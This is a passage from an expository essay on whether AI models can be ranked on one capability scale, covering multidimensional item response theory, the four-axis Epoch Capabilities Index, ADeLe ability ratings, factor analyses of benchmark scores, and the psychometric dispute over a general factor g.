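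Hooker, Finkelman and Schwartzman (2009), in *Paradoxical Results in Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, gave a proof that such results are bound to arise with the compensatory formula if testers use maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the abilities that make the observed answers most probable. They questioned whether anyone should use these models to score high-stakes exams. Jordan and Spiess (2017), in *A New Explanation and Proof of the Paradoxical Scoring Results*, found an error in the proof but proved its main conclusion another way. Finkelman, Hooker and Wang (2010), in *Prevalence and Magnitude of Paradoxical Results in Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, often found such results in a working test designed to measure two dimensions.

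van Rijn and Rijmen (2012), in *A Note on Explaining Away and Paradoxical Results*, reply that the paradox is a case of "explaining away", a familiar pattern in reasoning about causes. If a car won't start, the battery may be flat or the tank may be empty. Finding that the battery is flat makes an empty tank less likely, because the failure no longer needs a second explanation. In the same way, if the pupil turns out to be better at mathematics, their success on the mixed questions is weaker evidence of spatial ability.

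This is a good defence of the lower figure as an estimate, but it won't satisfy a pupil who loses a place because of it. A rule that restricted AI models above a certain level on one axis would have the same problem, since a model could drop below the limit by answering more questions correctly. But predictions for the tasks in the example don't get worse. The pupil's expected score rises on the pure maths questions and stays the same on the mixed ones. It falls only on purely spatial questions, which the test doesn't contain.

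### Four axes, with people among the test-takers

Including people makes the need for several axes more obvious. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and score near chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. A single scale can't place people above those models on one benchmark and below them on the other. The four-axis version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, from September 2026, gives every test-taker four abilities and includes nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of domain experts. It uses the compensatory formula with positive loadings only, and each benchmark's curve starts at the score expected from guessing. Its developers also tried the non-compensatory formula, but the fit never converged, and a mixture of the two converged only under heavy constraints and made worse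 predictions.

The developers named each axis after looking at the benchmarks that depend on it almost exclusively.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Where the best AI models stand |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT) | Above average humans, about level with skilled generalists, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | Chemistry and biology questions, GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group of people |
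| Agentic Capabilities | Long practical tasks (GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro) | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy QA | Older question sets (OpenBookQA, BoolQ) | Below people, but only models from mid-2024 or earlier took the tests |

Skilled generalists are mostly well-educated people working outside their own field. Models have a large lead on some science tests. On one set of chemistry questions, the best model scored 81% and experts scored 43%. The developers think scores on this axis depend more on broad recall than on the ability to do research, because every model on it since 2023 scores above the human groups.

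These comparisons are based on little data. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has scores on about six benchmarks. The scores for some human groups come from very few people. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, one computer science PhD student "who does not especially like mathematics" represents the skilled generalists, and one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad represents the experts.

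With so little data, many combinations of abilities and loadings explain the scores equally well, and the first runs of the fit produced two different sets of axes. The developers therefore added two assumptions about order. The first is a strict partial order among the groups of people, in which an expert must be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, and a committee at least as good as one of its members. This order doesn't specify whether a top performer is better than a committee of experts. The second assumption favors fits in which each new release in a family of AI models improves on the last, by more when more time has passed, but the fit can still show a decline if the scores do. Runs with only the first assumption still produced different axes, while runs with both all produced the same four. Runs with three axes produced different sets again, even with both assumptions.

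The developers compared versions by withholding some scores and adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that each version gave them. The four-axis version beat the one-axis version by about 1,000 points, with a standard error of 33. The ordering assumptions account for only about 107 of those points, so most of the improvement comes from the extra axes. But the one-axis version in this comparison had to predict scores on all the benchmarks, including eight that people find easy and that the developers drop from their usual one-axis index because it can't handle them. Some of the 1,000 points must come from those eight benchmarks, and the result doesn't show how much better four axes would predict the scores of AI models alone.

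The ten final runs produce matching axes, but four of them place people differently from the other six. In these four runs, the human groups are an average of 2.7 units lower on Agentic Capabilities and 0.7 higher on Fluid Intelligence. The positions of 18 small or old models on the agentic axis also differ. In these four runs, the best models are still below average humans on Fluid Intelligence and will soon pass every human group on Agentic Capabilities. The table above shows the results of the other six runs, but both groups of runs fit the scores equally well.

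The developers assumed some of the order that appears in the results. They required committees to outrank their members on every axis, so the index can't provide evidence of that, and it provides only weak evidence that new releases improve on all four axes. They assumed nothing about how people compare with AI models. Both groups of runs put the best models ahead of experts in scientific knowledge and behind them in fluid intelligence, so the two are incomparable in both. This may not last. If recent trends continue, AI models in the majority runs will reach the experts on fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and the top performers by mid-2028.

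### Eighteen abilities fixed in advance

All these methods derive the abilities from the test results of many models, so adding new models can change the scores of existing ones. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) avoids this by choosing the abilities first. Its method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), rates every question on 18 scales. Eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. Ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one, but they don't require more mathematical skill.

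The scales run from 0 to "5 or above", and each step up is meant to cut the share of people who could answer a question by about 90%. Roughly one person in a hundred could answer a level-3 question and one in a thousand a level-4 question, by a rule of thumb that Zhou and colleagues haven't yet calibrated. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five human raters, although all five were on the research team.

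A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that don't demand a higher level on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would pull that percentage below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. Other models' results don't affect the ability either. The ADeLe Team criticizes the Epoch Capabilities Index for lacking this stability and for having only one dimension.

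These profiles can explain results that look inconsistent. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but only 13.3% on the harder half of an olympiad benchmark. Its reasoning abilities are between 4.2 and 4.5, while the school problems typically require level 2 or below and the harder olympiad problems require about 4 and sometimes 5. The model also scored slightly lower on GPQA (59.1%) than on the easier half of the olympiad benchmark (61.8%). Although GPQA requires less reasoning, it was harder for the model because it requires more knowledge of natural and applied science.

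Across the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Reasoning models, including small ones, were clearly better than other models at quantitative and logical reasoning, identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. A small reasoning model and a large non-reasoning model can therefore be incomparable, because the small one reasons better and the large one knows more.

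How often this happens also depends on the tasks. If questions that made high demands on one scale always made high demands on the others, their loading vectors would point in roughly the same direction, and the models could nearly be ranked in a single order. Most correlations between the scales were low or moderate, and only two were above 0.8. This suggests that the loading vectors of questions in existing benchmarks point in many different directions, although the scales rate what a question requires, while loadings are estimated from models' answers.

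Zhou and colleagues then trained a separate predictor for each AI model to estimate, from a question's ratings, whether the model will answer it correctly. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that the predictor assigns a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5. The predictors averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions also reached about 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped much further on new benchmarks. It also needed about 300 hours on a graphics processor, while the predictor based on ratings needed four seconds on an ordinary processor.

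These results show that the 18 ratings capture much of what makes questions hard for AI models. They tell us less about whether models can be ranked, because each predictor sorts questions for a single model and doesn't compare models. The predictors also learn directly from the ratings and don't use the ability profiles. The ADeLe Team says the initial choice of dimensions matters little as long as researchers check how well they predict, so there is no reason to think 18 is the true number of abilities. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, which is now old. The study also had so few questions at the top level that its estimates of the best models' highest abilities are extrapolations.

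### Fits to individual questions

The four-axis index, like the original, uses average scores on whole benchmarks. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the individual answers of 41 models to three sets of maths questions. Language models first listed which of 35 abilities each question needed, from algebra to finding errors in an argument, with checks by experts. These lists fix many loadings at zero and tie each axis to a named skill, so the axes can't rotate freely. The paper also constrains the fit so that more of any ability never lowers a model's predicted score.

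The fit predicted answers to new questions with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 across benchmarks. Nineteen of the abilities had more than ten questions in all three sets, and for 14 of these, the three sets gave at least moderately similar rankings of the models (rank correlations above 0.5). This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the abilities are separate, because a single mathematical ability behind all 35 would also produce similar rankings.

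Shang and colleagues test more directly whether one ranking is enough. They used 11 sets of questions from HELM, a large collection of benchmark results, and fitted each set separately. Their method describes each AI model by several abilities and uses a question's text to estimate how much the question depends on each. They compared it with a one-ability model and with each AI model's average score, both of which rank the AI models in the same order on every question in a set. Their method consistently predicted better which AI models would get a particular question right. So even within one set, which AI model is ahead depends on the question, and the question's text gives some indication of which one it will be.

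The improvement may be less general than it sounds, because Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile of their results, which only the most predictable tenth of questions exceed. Another method, which gives each AI model its own weights without assuming shared abilities, did better on some sets and worse on others. The evidence that the order changes is therefore stronger than the evidence that a few shared abilities explain why.

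Shang and colleagues also used fits from one set to make predictions about another. Their predictions of which questions would be hard for a given model were often little better than guesses. They were better at predicting which models would do best on a given question, though this varied a lot between sets. We would expect this if AI models also differ in a more general ability that matters across very different questions.

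## What factor analyses of benchmark results have found

Before researchers fit an item response model, they have to choose how many abilities it will include. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses one, its four-axis version uses four, and ADeLe uses eighteen. Researchers can estimate the number of abilities from the scores with factor analysis, which psychologists have applied to mental tests since the early twentieth century.

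Factor analysis starts from the correlations between tests. AI benchmarks usually show a positive manifold, meaning that every test correlates positively with every other. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median correlation of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. (Its notes on method give the two figures the other way round, but the gap is small either way.) So a model's score on one coding benchmark predicts its mathematics scores almost as well as its other coding scores.

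### Factors, components and chance

The simplest version of factor analysis gives each AI model one number, f, and assumes that

score on benchmark j = λⱼf + eⱼ

Here λⱼ is the benchmark's loading on the factor, and eⱼ is everything specific to that benchmark, including noise. The equation is a linear counterpart of the item response formula. The scores and the factor are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If the eⱼ terms are unrelated to the factor and to each other, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings.

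Suppose four benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on a single factor. The first two should correlate at 0.72 and the last two at 0.42, the products of their loadings. Squaring a loading gives the share of that benchmark's variance that comes from the factor. The four squares add up to 2.3 out of a possible 4, so the factor accounts for 57.5% of the total variance. But it accounts for 100% of the common variance, the part that comes from shared factors, because it is the only factor. Studies report both percentages, and a factor's share of common variance is always larger than its share of total variance.

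Principal component analysis doesn't separate the common part from the specific part. It finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The variance of each component is called its eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks. If p benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share of total variance is

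(1 + (p − 1)r) / p

The first principal component's share of the variance therefore adds little information beyond the average correlation between benchmarks. It is also higher when there are fewer benchmarks. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the share is 54% for twelve benchmarks and 62.5% for four.

Even unrelated scores correlate slightly by chance, so some components will look large. To account for this, parallel analysis generates many sets of random scores of the same size as the real data. Researchers keep a component only if its eigenvalue is higher than 95% of the eigenvalues in the same position in the random sets. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied the test to 96 configurations of AI models on twelve benchmarks. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so only the first component passed.

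It is hard for a second factor to pass this test when the first is very large. Zhu's twelve eigenvalues add up to 12, and the first leaves 2.47 for the other eleven. The second eigenvalue would have had to be nearly two-thirds of that remainder to reach its threshold. A one-factor result therefore means that the data contain no second factor of that size, but smaller ones may well exist.

Other rules for choosing the number of factors give different results. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a better fit and penalizes extra factors, favours four factors in Zhu's data. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon and colleagues (2026) applied looser rules to 60 models and 44 benchmarks and kept eight factors.

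### The studies and their numbers

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, summarizes two early studies. One of them, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29 language models released between June 2021 and January 2023 and found three factors, which the researchers labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension was the largest, and it correlated moderately with the other two (0.43 and 0.51). The three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual standards of social science, as the researchers expected with so few models.

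Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed the results of 591 models on twelve tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, the study best known for finding a general factor. They tried to group the tests under abilities from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no such grouping fitted acceptably. The structure that fitted had a general factor (g), on which every test loaded heavily, and a narrower second factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The average loading on the general factor was 0.81, which corresponds to 65.6% of the total variance.

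Later work used more models, newer models or more tests. Kearns used 4,395 open-weight models and 19 sets of puzzles from a single benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracked a few benchmarks over time. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) covered the widest collection of benchmarks, although fewer than a quarter of the possible scores exist. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) avoided such gaps by using WILD, a dataset of 65 models' answers to the same 109,564 questions. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

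| Study | AI models | Tests | Factors or components | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 33% of common variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 2 | 65.6% of total |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | 72% of common |
| Epoch AI | not given | up to 39 | 1, and a borderline second | about 50% of total |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% of total |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% of total |
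| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | 3 | not given |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | 2 | 78% to 90% of total, in small subsets without gaps |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | 79.4% of total |

The figures in the last column don't all measure the same quantity, so they aren't comparable. Zhu's headline figure, for example, is that the first factor accounts for 74.5% of common variance. If only one factor is extracted, it accounts for all the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three to calculate this figure, though parallel analysis supported only one. The same first factor accounts for about 65% of total variance. With one row per underlying model, the 74.5% becomes 90.2%, and with ranks in place of scores it becomes 94.5%. Choices like these may entirely explain a gap of ten or fifteen points between two studies.

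The strength of the general factor also depends on which tests are included. Haznitrama and colleagues found that all ten standard benchmarks loaded above 0.76 on the single factor. They also tested up to ten models on picture puzzles in which the solver infers a pattern and fills in a missing piece. Scores on these puzzles had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. They correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract puzzles, though only six models had both scores. A collection with more tests of this kind would have a weaker general factor.

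### Model size

Larger models do better on most tasks. This alone could make unrelated abilities rise and fall together across a sample that mixes small and large models, and Kearns argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for size. Size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), does explain 47% of the variation in models' scores on this factor.

Kearns removed the part of each puzzle score that model size predicted. The average correlation between the puzzles then fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, out of a possible 19. Size therefore accounts for a substantial part of the general factor, but only about a quarter of the average correlation.

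The argument that the general factor is an illusion rests on a second analysis, which included size in the factor model. The largest factor's share of common variance dropped from 72% to 41%, and the second largest held 36%. But this analysis also transformed the scores to straighten the S-curve. When Kearns fitted the transformed scores without size, the two largest factors held 41% and 37%. The drop therefore came with the transformation, and adding size made almost no further difference.

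Two factors of similar size also don't rule out a general one. Researchers can rotate factors, as they can the axes in multidimensional item response theory, and rotation can spread the variance of one general factor over several. In Kearns's final factor model, scores on both large factors rise with the size of the AI model, as they would if both factors reflected a more general one.

### Release date and mixed generations

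Most leading companies no longer publish the sizes of their models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Zhu captured the data on July 6, 2026, from the public leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each of which is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Enough scores were available for 421 of them to pass Zhu's coverage rule, and 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu wrote down four hypotheses and their pass marks before capturing the data.

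Zhu's test required only that the first factor account for more than half of the common variance, and it accounted for 74.5%. Release date explained about half of the variation in the factor's scores (R² = 0.505). Zhu then subtracted the linear trend over time from every benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell to 59.6%. Zhu reported this result as a failure because the drop of 14.9 points was just short of the 15 needed to pass.

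The drop narrowly missed the pass mark, but this means little. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, and the drop was 24.1 points when the analysis used one row per underlying model. Zhu had also set the pass mark after misreading a result in Kearns, a fall from 72% to 41%, as the effect of removing size.

Krakauer did the same with 19 models and five benchmarks. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variation on each benchmark. Removing the release-date trend lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%, but all the correlations stayed positive and parallel analysis still kept one component. In both studies, the trend inflates the general factor but doesn't account for all of it.

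Newer models are better, so subtracting the trend removes real differences in ability along with anything misleading, as Zhu acknowledges. Whether to subtract it depends on the comparison someone wants to make. For example, knowing that all of this month's models beat last year's doesn't help a buyer choose among them.

An invented example shows how far a mixture of generations can mislead.

| | Coding | Mathematics |
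|---|---|---|
| Old model P | 20 | 40 |
| Old model Q | 40 | 20 |
| New model R | 70 | 90 |
| New model S | 90 | 70 |

Within each generation, the model that is better at coding is worse at mathematics, so P cannot be ranked against Q, or R against S. But both new models score higher than both old ones in both subjects, which is enough to produce a strong general factor. Across all four models, the correlation between coding and mathematics scores is 0.72, about the median that Epoch AI found between real benchmarks, and the first principal component accounts for 86% of the variance.

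Real samples often have this structure. One of Epoch AI's benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (released in 2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Even on Zhu's recent leaderboard, a larger sample of 409 configurations divided most naturally into a group of 302 weaker ones, with a median release date of September 2025, and a group of 107 stronger ones, with a median of March 2026.

### Krakauer's fall from 92% to 64%

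Comparing only models from the same period should remove much of this effect. Krakauer divided the years since 2019 into four periods and calculated the first component separately for each, using four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and coding.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
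| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that companies all trained ever larger models on more text until early 2024, then began to specialize. Reasoning models and models trained specifically for code would have made the abilities less correlated.

The 64% is very weak evidence for this, because the last period includes only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks were unrelated. Krakauer says parallel analysis can't be applied to so few models, and calls the apparent second factor a descriptive observation.

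A comparison on five benchmarks, with a set of graduate-level science questions added, covers seven models in each of the two middle periods. The share fell from 92% in the earlier period to 77% in the later one. Krakauer attributes the drop to real divergence, arguing that progress over time hardly matters within a period. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months and the later one six, and scores on the competition mathematics benchmark were rising by about 34 points a year, so general progress had more time to push up the correlations in the earlier period. Saturation could also have contributed, since scores that bunch near 100% leave mostly noise to correlate. Specialization may be real, but fourteen models are too few to separate it from these other causes.

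Krakauer also looks for specialization beyond the general factor. After subtracting the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but most of the negative correlation results from the subtraction itself. The component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to nearly zero, and a model that is above its own level on one benchmark must be below it on others. Five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25.

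The ten individual correlations are more informative than their average. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated (0.59), as were school mathematics and coding (0.53), while school mathematics and graduate-level science were negatively correlated (−0.80). Some of these correlations are unstable. For example, the one between competition mathematics and graduate-level science fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between the two middle periods.

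### The same correlations from different scores

All of the tests described so far share a limit that more data wouldn't remove. Factor analysis, principal components and parallel analysis work from the table of correlations between benchmarks and make no further use of individual models' scores. Different sets of scores can produce the same table, and each test must then find the same number of factors in all of them.

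Here is a second invented set of scores.

| | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Model T | 20 | 20 |
| Model U | 30 | 70 |
| Model V | 40 | 80 |
| Model W | 90 | 90 |

Each model dominates the one above it, so dominance ranks all six pairs, compared with only four of six for P, Q, R and S. In both sets, the correlation between coding and mathematics is 0.72 and the first component accounts for 86% of the variance, so a factor analyst who saw only the correlations couldn't tell the sets apart.

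A one-factor result therefore means that a single factor can reproduce the correlations. It may not reproduce the scores themselves, including which of two models did better on a given test. Researchers can check whether it does by hiding some scores and using the factor to predict them.

### Predicting hidden scores

Zhu's other two hypotheses test whether what Zhu calls economic benchmarks measure something that general benchmarks don't. Four of the twelve benchmarks are economic. They imitate paid professional work or long tasks that require software tools, such as handling a bank customer's request according to company policy.

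The correlation test did not separate the economic benchmarks from the others. After Zhu adjusted for release date, parallel analysis still kept only one factor, so there was no separate economic factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. The other two factors covered mostly academic knowledge and difficult physics. But the three factors were strongly correlated and the loadings were very uncertain, and Zhu treats the pattern as a hypothesis for others to test.

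Zhu tested prediction by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting each model's score on it from its scores on the other eleven. One set of predictions used only the model's average score on those eleven, and another used three factors calculated from them. Zhu recalculated the factors for each group of models without that group's scores, so that the scores being predicted could not influence the factors.

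The average alone explained 77% of the variation on the economic benchmarks, and using three factors raised this to 81%. Mean squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where always guessing the mean would give an error of about 1. The improvement appeared with anywhere from two to five factors, and it was slightly larger (0.048) on the eight non-economic benchmarks. So the factors add information to the average across the whole set of benchmarks, not only those for professional work.

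Whether three factors predict better than the average depends on the prediction method. Zhu found that they did with two kinds of linear regression. With two methods built from decision trees, which sort models into groups by their scores, the three factors did worse than the average on all four economic benchmarks. The losses were 0.23 and 0.18, several times larger than the gain with linear regression.

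The linear result deserves more weight, because linear regression predicted best with either kind of input. Decision trees need a lot of data, and with three inputs and fewer than a hundred models, they probably fit noise. But Zhu's plan hadn't specified a method, so readers have to trust a choice Zhu made afterwards. Zhu also never held out all four economic benchmarks together. When the target was the newer version of Terminal-Bench, a test of work on a computer's command line, the predictors still included a harder set of tasks from the same family, so some of the gain may come from closely related tasks.

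Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, then predicted them using one, two or more numbers per model. Using two numbers gave the smallest errors. Their final method, which adds an overall level for each model to the two numbers, typically missed by 4.6 points. Only 23% of the table has scores, so the models may differ in more than two ways that the data are too sparse to show.

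The other evidence is weaker. Two components explained over 90% of the variance in subsets of the table with no missing scores, but one of these subsets has thirteen benchmarks and only six models. Five components can always explain all the variance among six models, however many benchmarks there are.

Krumdick and colleagues analyzed individual questions, using an item response model that has one ability affecting every question and others affecting only some. From a new AI model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions, they predicted its accuracy on 112 tasks it hadn't attempted, with an average error below seven percentage points. An item response model with only one ability predicted less accurately. The difference was much smaller for new questions from tasks the AI model had already attempted, which makes sense if the extra abilities describe how tasks differ. Their main analysis leaves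 out reasoning models, so it covers few of the models now in use.

### Where the studies agree

In these studies, the correlations between benchmarks are almost all positive, and one dimension accounts for far more of the variation than any other in nearly every sample. Model size and release date inflate that dimension's share, but the dimension remains after researchers remove the effect of either one. All three studies that predicted hidden scores did so more accurately with several numbers per model than with one, at least with the methods that predicted best.

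The analyses agree less about what the additional dimensions are. Epoch AI's second component separates long tasks on a computer from vision and advanced mathematics. The five models highest on it are all versions of Claude and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, the second factor also has several Claude models at one end and competition mathematics at the other, but some of the computer tasks are at the mathematics end, while coding and long documents are at the Claude end. Krakauer's leftover correlations pair coding with school mathematics, and Zhu's three factors separate practical work from academic knowledge and hard physics.

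These differences are easy to explain, since the studies used different tests and different generations of models, and small factors are hard to estimate. But they mean that nobody has yet found a second ability consistent enough across studies to report alongside the general one. The smaller factors may still decide which of two models released in the same month ranks higher, and the first factor's share of the variance doesn't show how often this happens.

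## What a general factor does and does not show: the dispute over g

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists find a large first factor in their scores. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman explained this pattern by a single general ability, which psychologists now call g. Psychologists still disagree about what causes the factor.

van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, distinguish two ways to interpret such a factor. On the reflective interpretation, it represents a real quantity that causes the scores, as the temperature of a room causes the readings on several cheap thermometers. On the formative interpretation, it is only an index calculated from the scores. An economic index summarizes how companies are doing, but it doesn't cause their success. If g is a real quantity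 in AI models, one model can have more of it than another, just as one room can be warmer than another. If it is an index, models with quite different strengths can have the same value.

### Spearman's theory

The statistician Cosma Shalizi describes Spearman's original theory in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), an essay critical of g. A pupil's mark in English is the sum of general ability, an ability specific to English, and noise. The specific abilities are unrelated, so this is the one-factor model from the previous section, in which each correlation is the product of two loadings. It follows that for any four tests

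r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃

With that section's loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, both sides equal 0.302. Spearman's early data came close to this pattern, but data from larger and more varied sets of tests didn't. Later researchers kept g and added smaller factors for abilities such as verbal and spatial skill. In people, g typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in intelligence tests, as Conway, Kovacs and colleagues note in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021).

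### Thomson's dice

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed that even a good match with Spearman's pattern wouldn't prove that g exists. Thomson used dice in place of abilities. Each test had its own set of dice, and a boy's score on it was the sum of their values. Two tests correlated only if they had dice in common:

correlation = shared dice / √(dice in first test × dice in second test)

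One test used 20 dice and another used 21, and they shared five, so their correlation was 5 / √420, or 0.24.

Thomson's ten tests used 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted toward only one test each, and none counted toward more than five, so nothing resembled a general ability. Thomson and some students threw all 145 dice 36 times to imitate a class of 36 boys, then applied Spearman's statistical check for a general factor. Spearman took a value near 1 as proof of such a factor, and the dice averaged 1.04 (a correction for small samples can push the value above 1). Thomson also calculated the correlations for a second set of tests that did have a general factor, 19 dice common to all ten. The two sets of correlations differed by 0.016 on average, and distinguishing them would have taken more than a thousand boys.

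Thomson had chosen the overlaps between tests by hand to produce this result. In later versions of the theory, each test draws its elements at random from a large pool. Suppose the pool has N independent elements that all vary equally between people, and each test draws a random share p of them. Each test then uses pN elements. The chance that two tests both use a given element is p², so they share about p²N, and their correlation is about

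p²N / pN = p

With 1,000 elements and p = 0.7, each test uses 700 elements and any two tests share about 490, which gives a correlation of 0.7, about the median between real AI benchmarks. A factor analyst would find one factor, on which every test has a loading of √0.7, or 0.84. With twelve tests, the first principal component would account for 72.5% of the variance. But only about 14 of the 1,000 elements would appear in all twelve tests (0.7¹² ≈ 0.014), and they would make up 2% of each test.

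Now suppose that a test-taker either has or lacks each element, and scores one point for each of the test's elements they have. Test-taker A has 520 elements and B has 490, with 255 in common. On tests that draw 700 elements at random, A beats B about 98% of the time. But B has 235 elements that A lacks, and on a task that needs only those, B would get full marks and A would get zero.

Ranking people by how many elements they have gives a total order, which predicts results on broad tests very well. But person A dominates person B on every possible task only if A has all of B's elements and at least one more. If there are 1,000 elements and each person has each one with probability one half, the chance that A has all of B's elements is 0.75¹⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. Thomson's model therefore allows a strong general factor in a population where no two members can be ranked on every possible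 task.

Shalizi ran a similar simulation with 1,000 imaginary people, eleven tests and 2,766 independent abilities. In one run, a single factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and a standard statistical test gave no evidence that a second was needed (p = 0.71). The average over a thousand repetitions was 29%. Shalizi also generated random positive correlations between five imaginary tests, with no underlying abilities, and one factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average.

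The essay's title goes further than its argument. Shalizi accepts that a single ability might drive nearly all human mental performance, and objects only to treating factor analysis as evidence for it. Shalizi also points out that Thomson's model produces too strong a general factor. Its simulated scores easily passed the test for having only one factor, which scores from real intelligence tests fail.

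More data of the same kind wouldn't settle the dispute, because the two theories predict the same correlations. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a page of Shalizi's notes, suggests looking at the scores themselves. If there were only one ability plus noise, everyone's expected scores on several tests would lie along a straight line, while Thomson's model allows them to lie anywhere. Repeating the tests would average out the noise and show whether they lie on a line. But this could rule out only the simplest version of g, because in Spearman's theory, abilities specific to single tests would also keep people off the line, however often they took the tests.

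### The case for g

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, defends Spearman by arguing that Thomson merely divided general ability into pieces. If any element can contribute to any test, each element is already a bit of general ability. When two tests draw shares p₁ and p₂ of the elements, their correlation is √(p₁p₂), the product of the loadings √p₁ and √p₂, so each share is a squared loading. Tredoux adds that hard problems involve steps that depend on each other, so something has to coordinate the elements, and that coordination would itself be part of general intelligence.

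Tredoux is right that the number of elements a person has works like a general ability on broad tests. But the two theories differ on what people with equal general ability have in common. Under Spearman's original theory, two people with equal g differ only in skills specific to single tests. In Thomson's model, two people with 500 elements each might share none of them and still get similar scores on every broad test. This difference matters a great deal for whether one of them could check the other's work.

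Defenders of g also have evidence that it doesn't depend much on which tests researchers choose. *Still just 1 g* (2008) analysed five sets of tests taken by 500 Dutch seamen. The g factors from four of the sets correlated with one another at 0.95 or more. Correlations with the fifth, the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar reasoning tasks, were as low as 0.77. An earlier study had found that the g factors from three sets of tests were completely correlated.

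These results rule out the idea that each set of tests creates its own g, but not Thomson's model, which predicts much the same results. With p = 0.7, the average scores on two separate sets of twelve tests would correlate at 0.97, because each average nearly counts all of a person's elements. A set of very similar tasks would give a lower correlation, because it would keep drawing the same elements.

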